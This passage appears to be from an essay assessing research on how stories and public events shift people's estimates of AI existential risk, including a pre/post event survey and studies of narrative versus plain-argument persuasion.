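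Some evidence on persuasion comes from a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event consisted of a talk, a conversation between two sides and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after it. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

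The newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have been easier to impress. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone attended the same event. The audience also chose to come, and Soares is a co-author of both the book and the survey. The result still suggests that such events most affect the people least able to tell an argued step from a narrated one.

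*The As-If Machine* (2026) tests a more personal kind of fiction. Participants write a story about a policy risk that would normally seem distant, accepting or rejecting suggestions from an AI. The researchers then compare the effect of writing the story with that of a short ready-made description. The results are consistent with the idea that writing the story works by making the risk feel closer, but they don't establish it, because the researchers measured closeness and final attitudes at the same time.

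The paper also cites earlier research finding that a story about a single episode may not change people's attitudes to the wider system, and that stories change social attitudes best when they stay tied to credible and typical causes. If this holds for AI, the story of an executive who lets Friendlyface write all her emails may persuade more people than the story of a program that reasons its way into being Clippy.

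As a safeguard, the researchers told participants about the general scenario before they began. Mukobi's warning about wrong guesses also comes before the story, but Yudkowsky and Soares put theirs in an afterword, after the reader has seen Sable win.

A fairer test of persuasion would assign texts to readers at random. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did this with AI experts, who each read one of four passages: a summary of the case for worry by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI misuse. But these texts differ in author, subject and argument as well as vividness, so a difference in their effects would be hard to attribute to storytelling. In a cleaner experiment, one group could read the Sable chapters as published while another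 read the same steps as a plain list, with the reasons for each and no characters.
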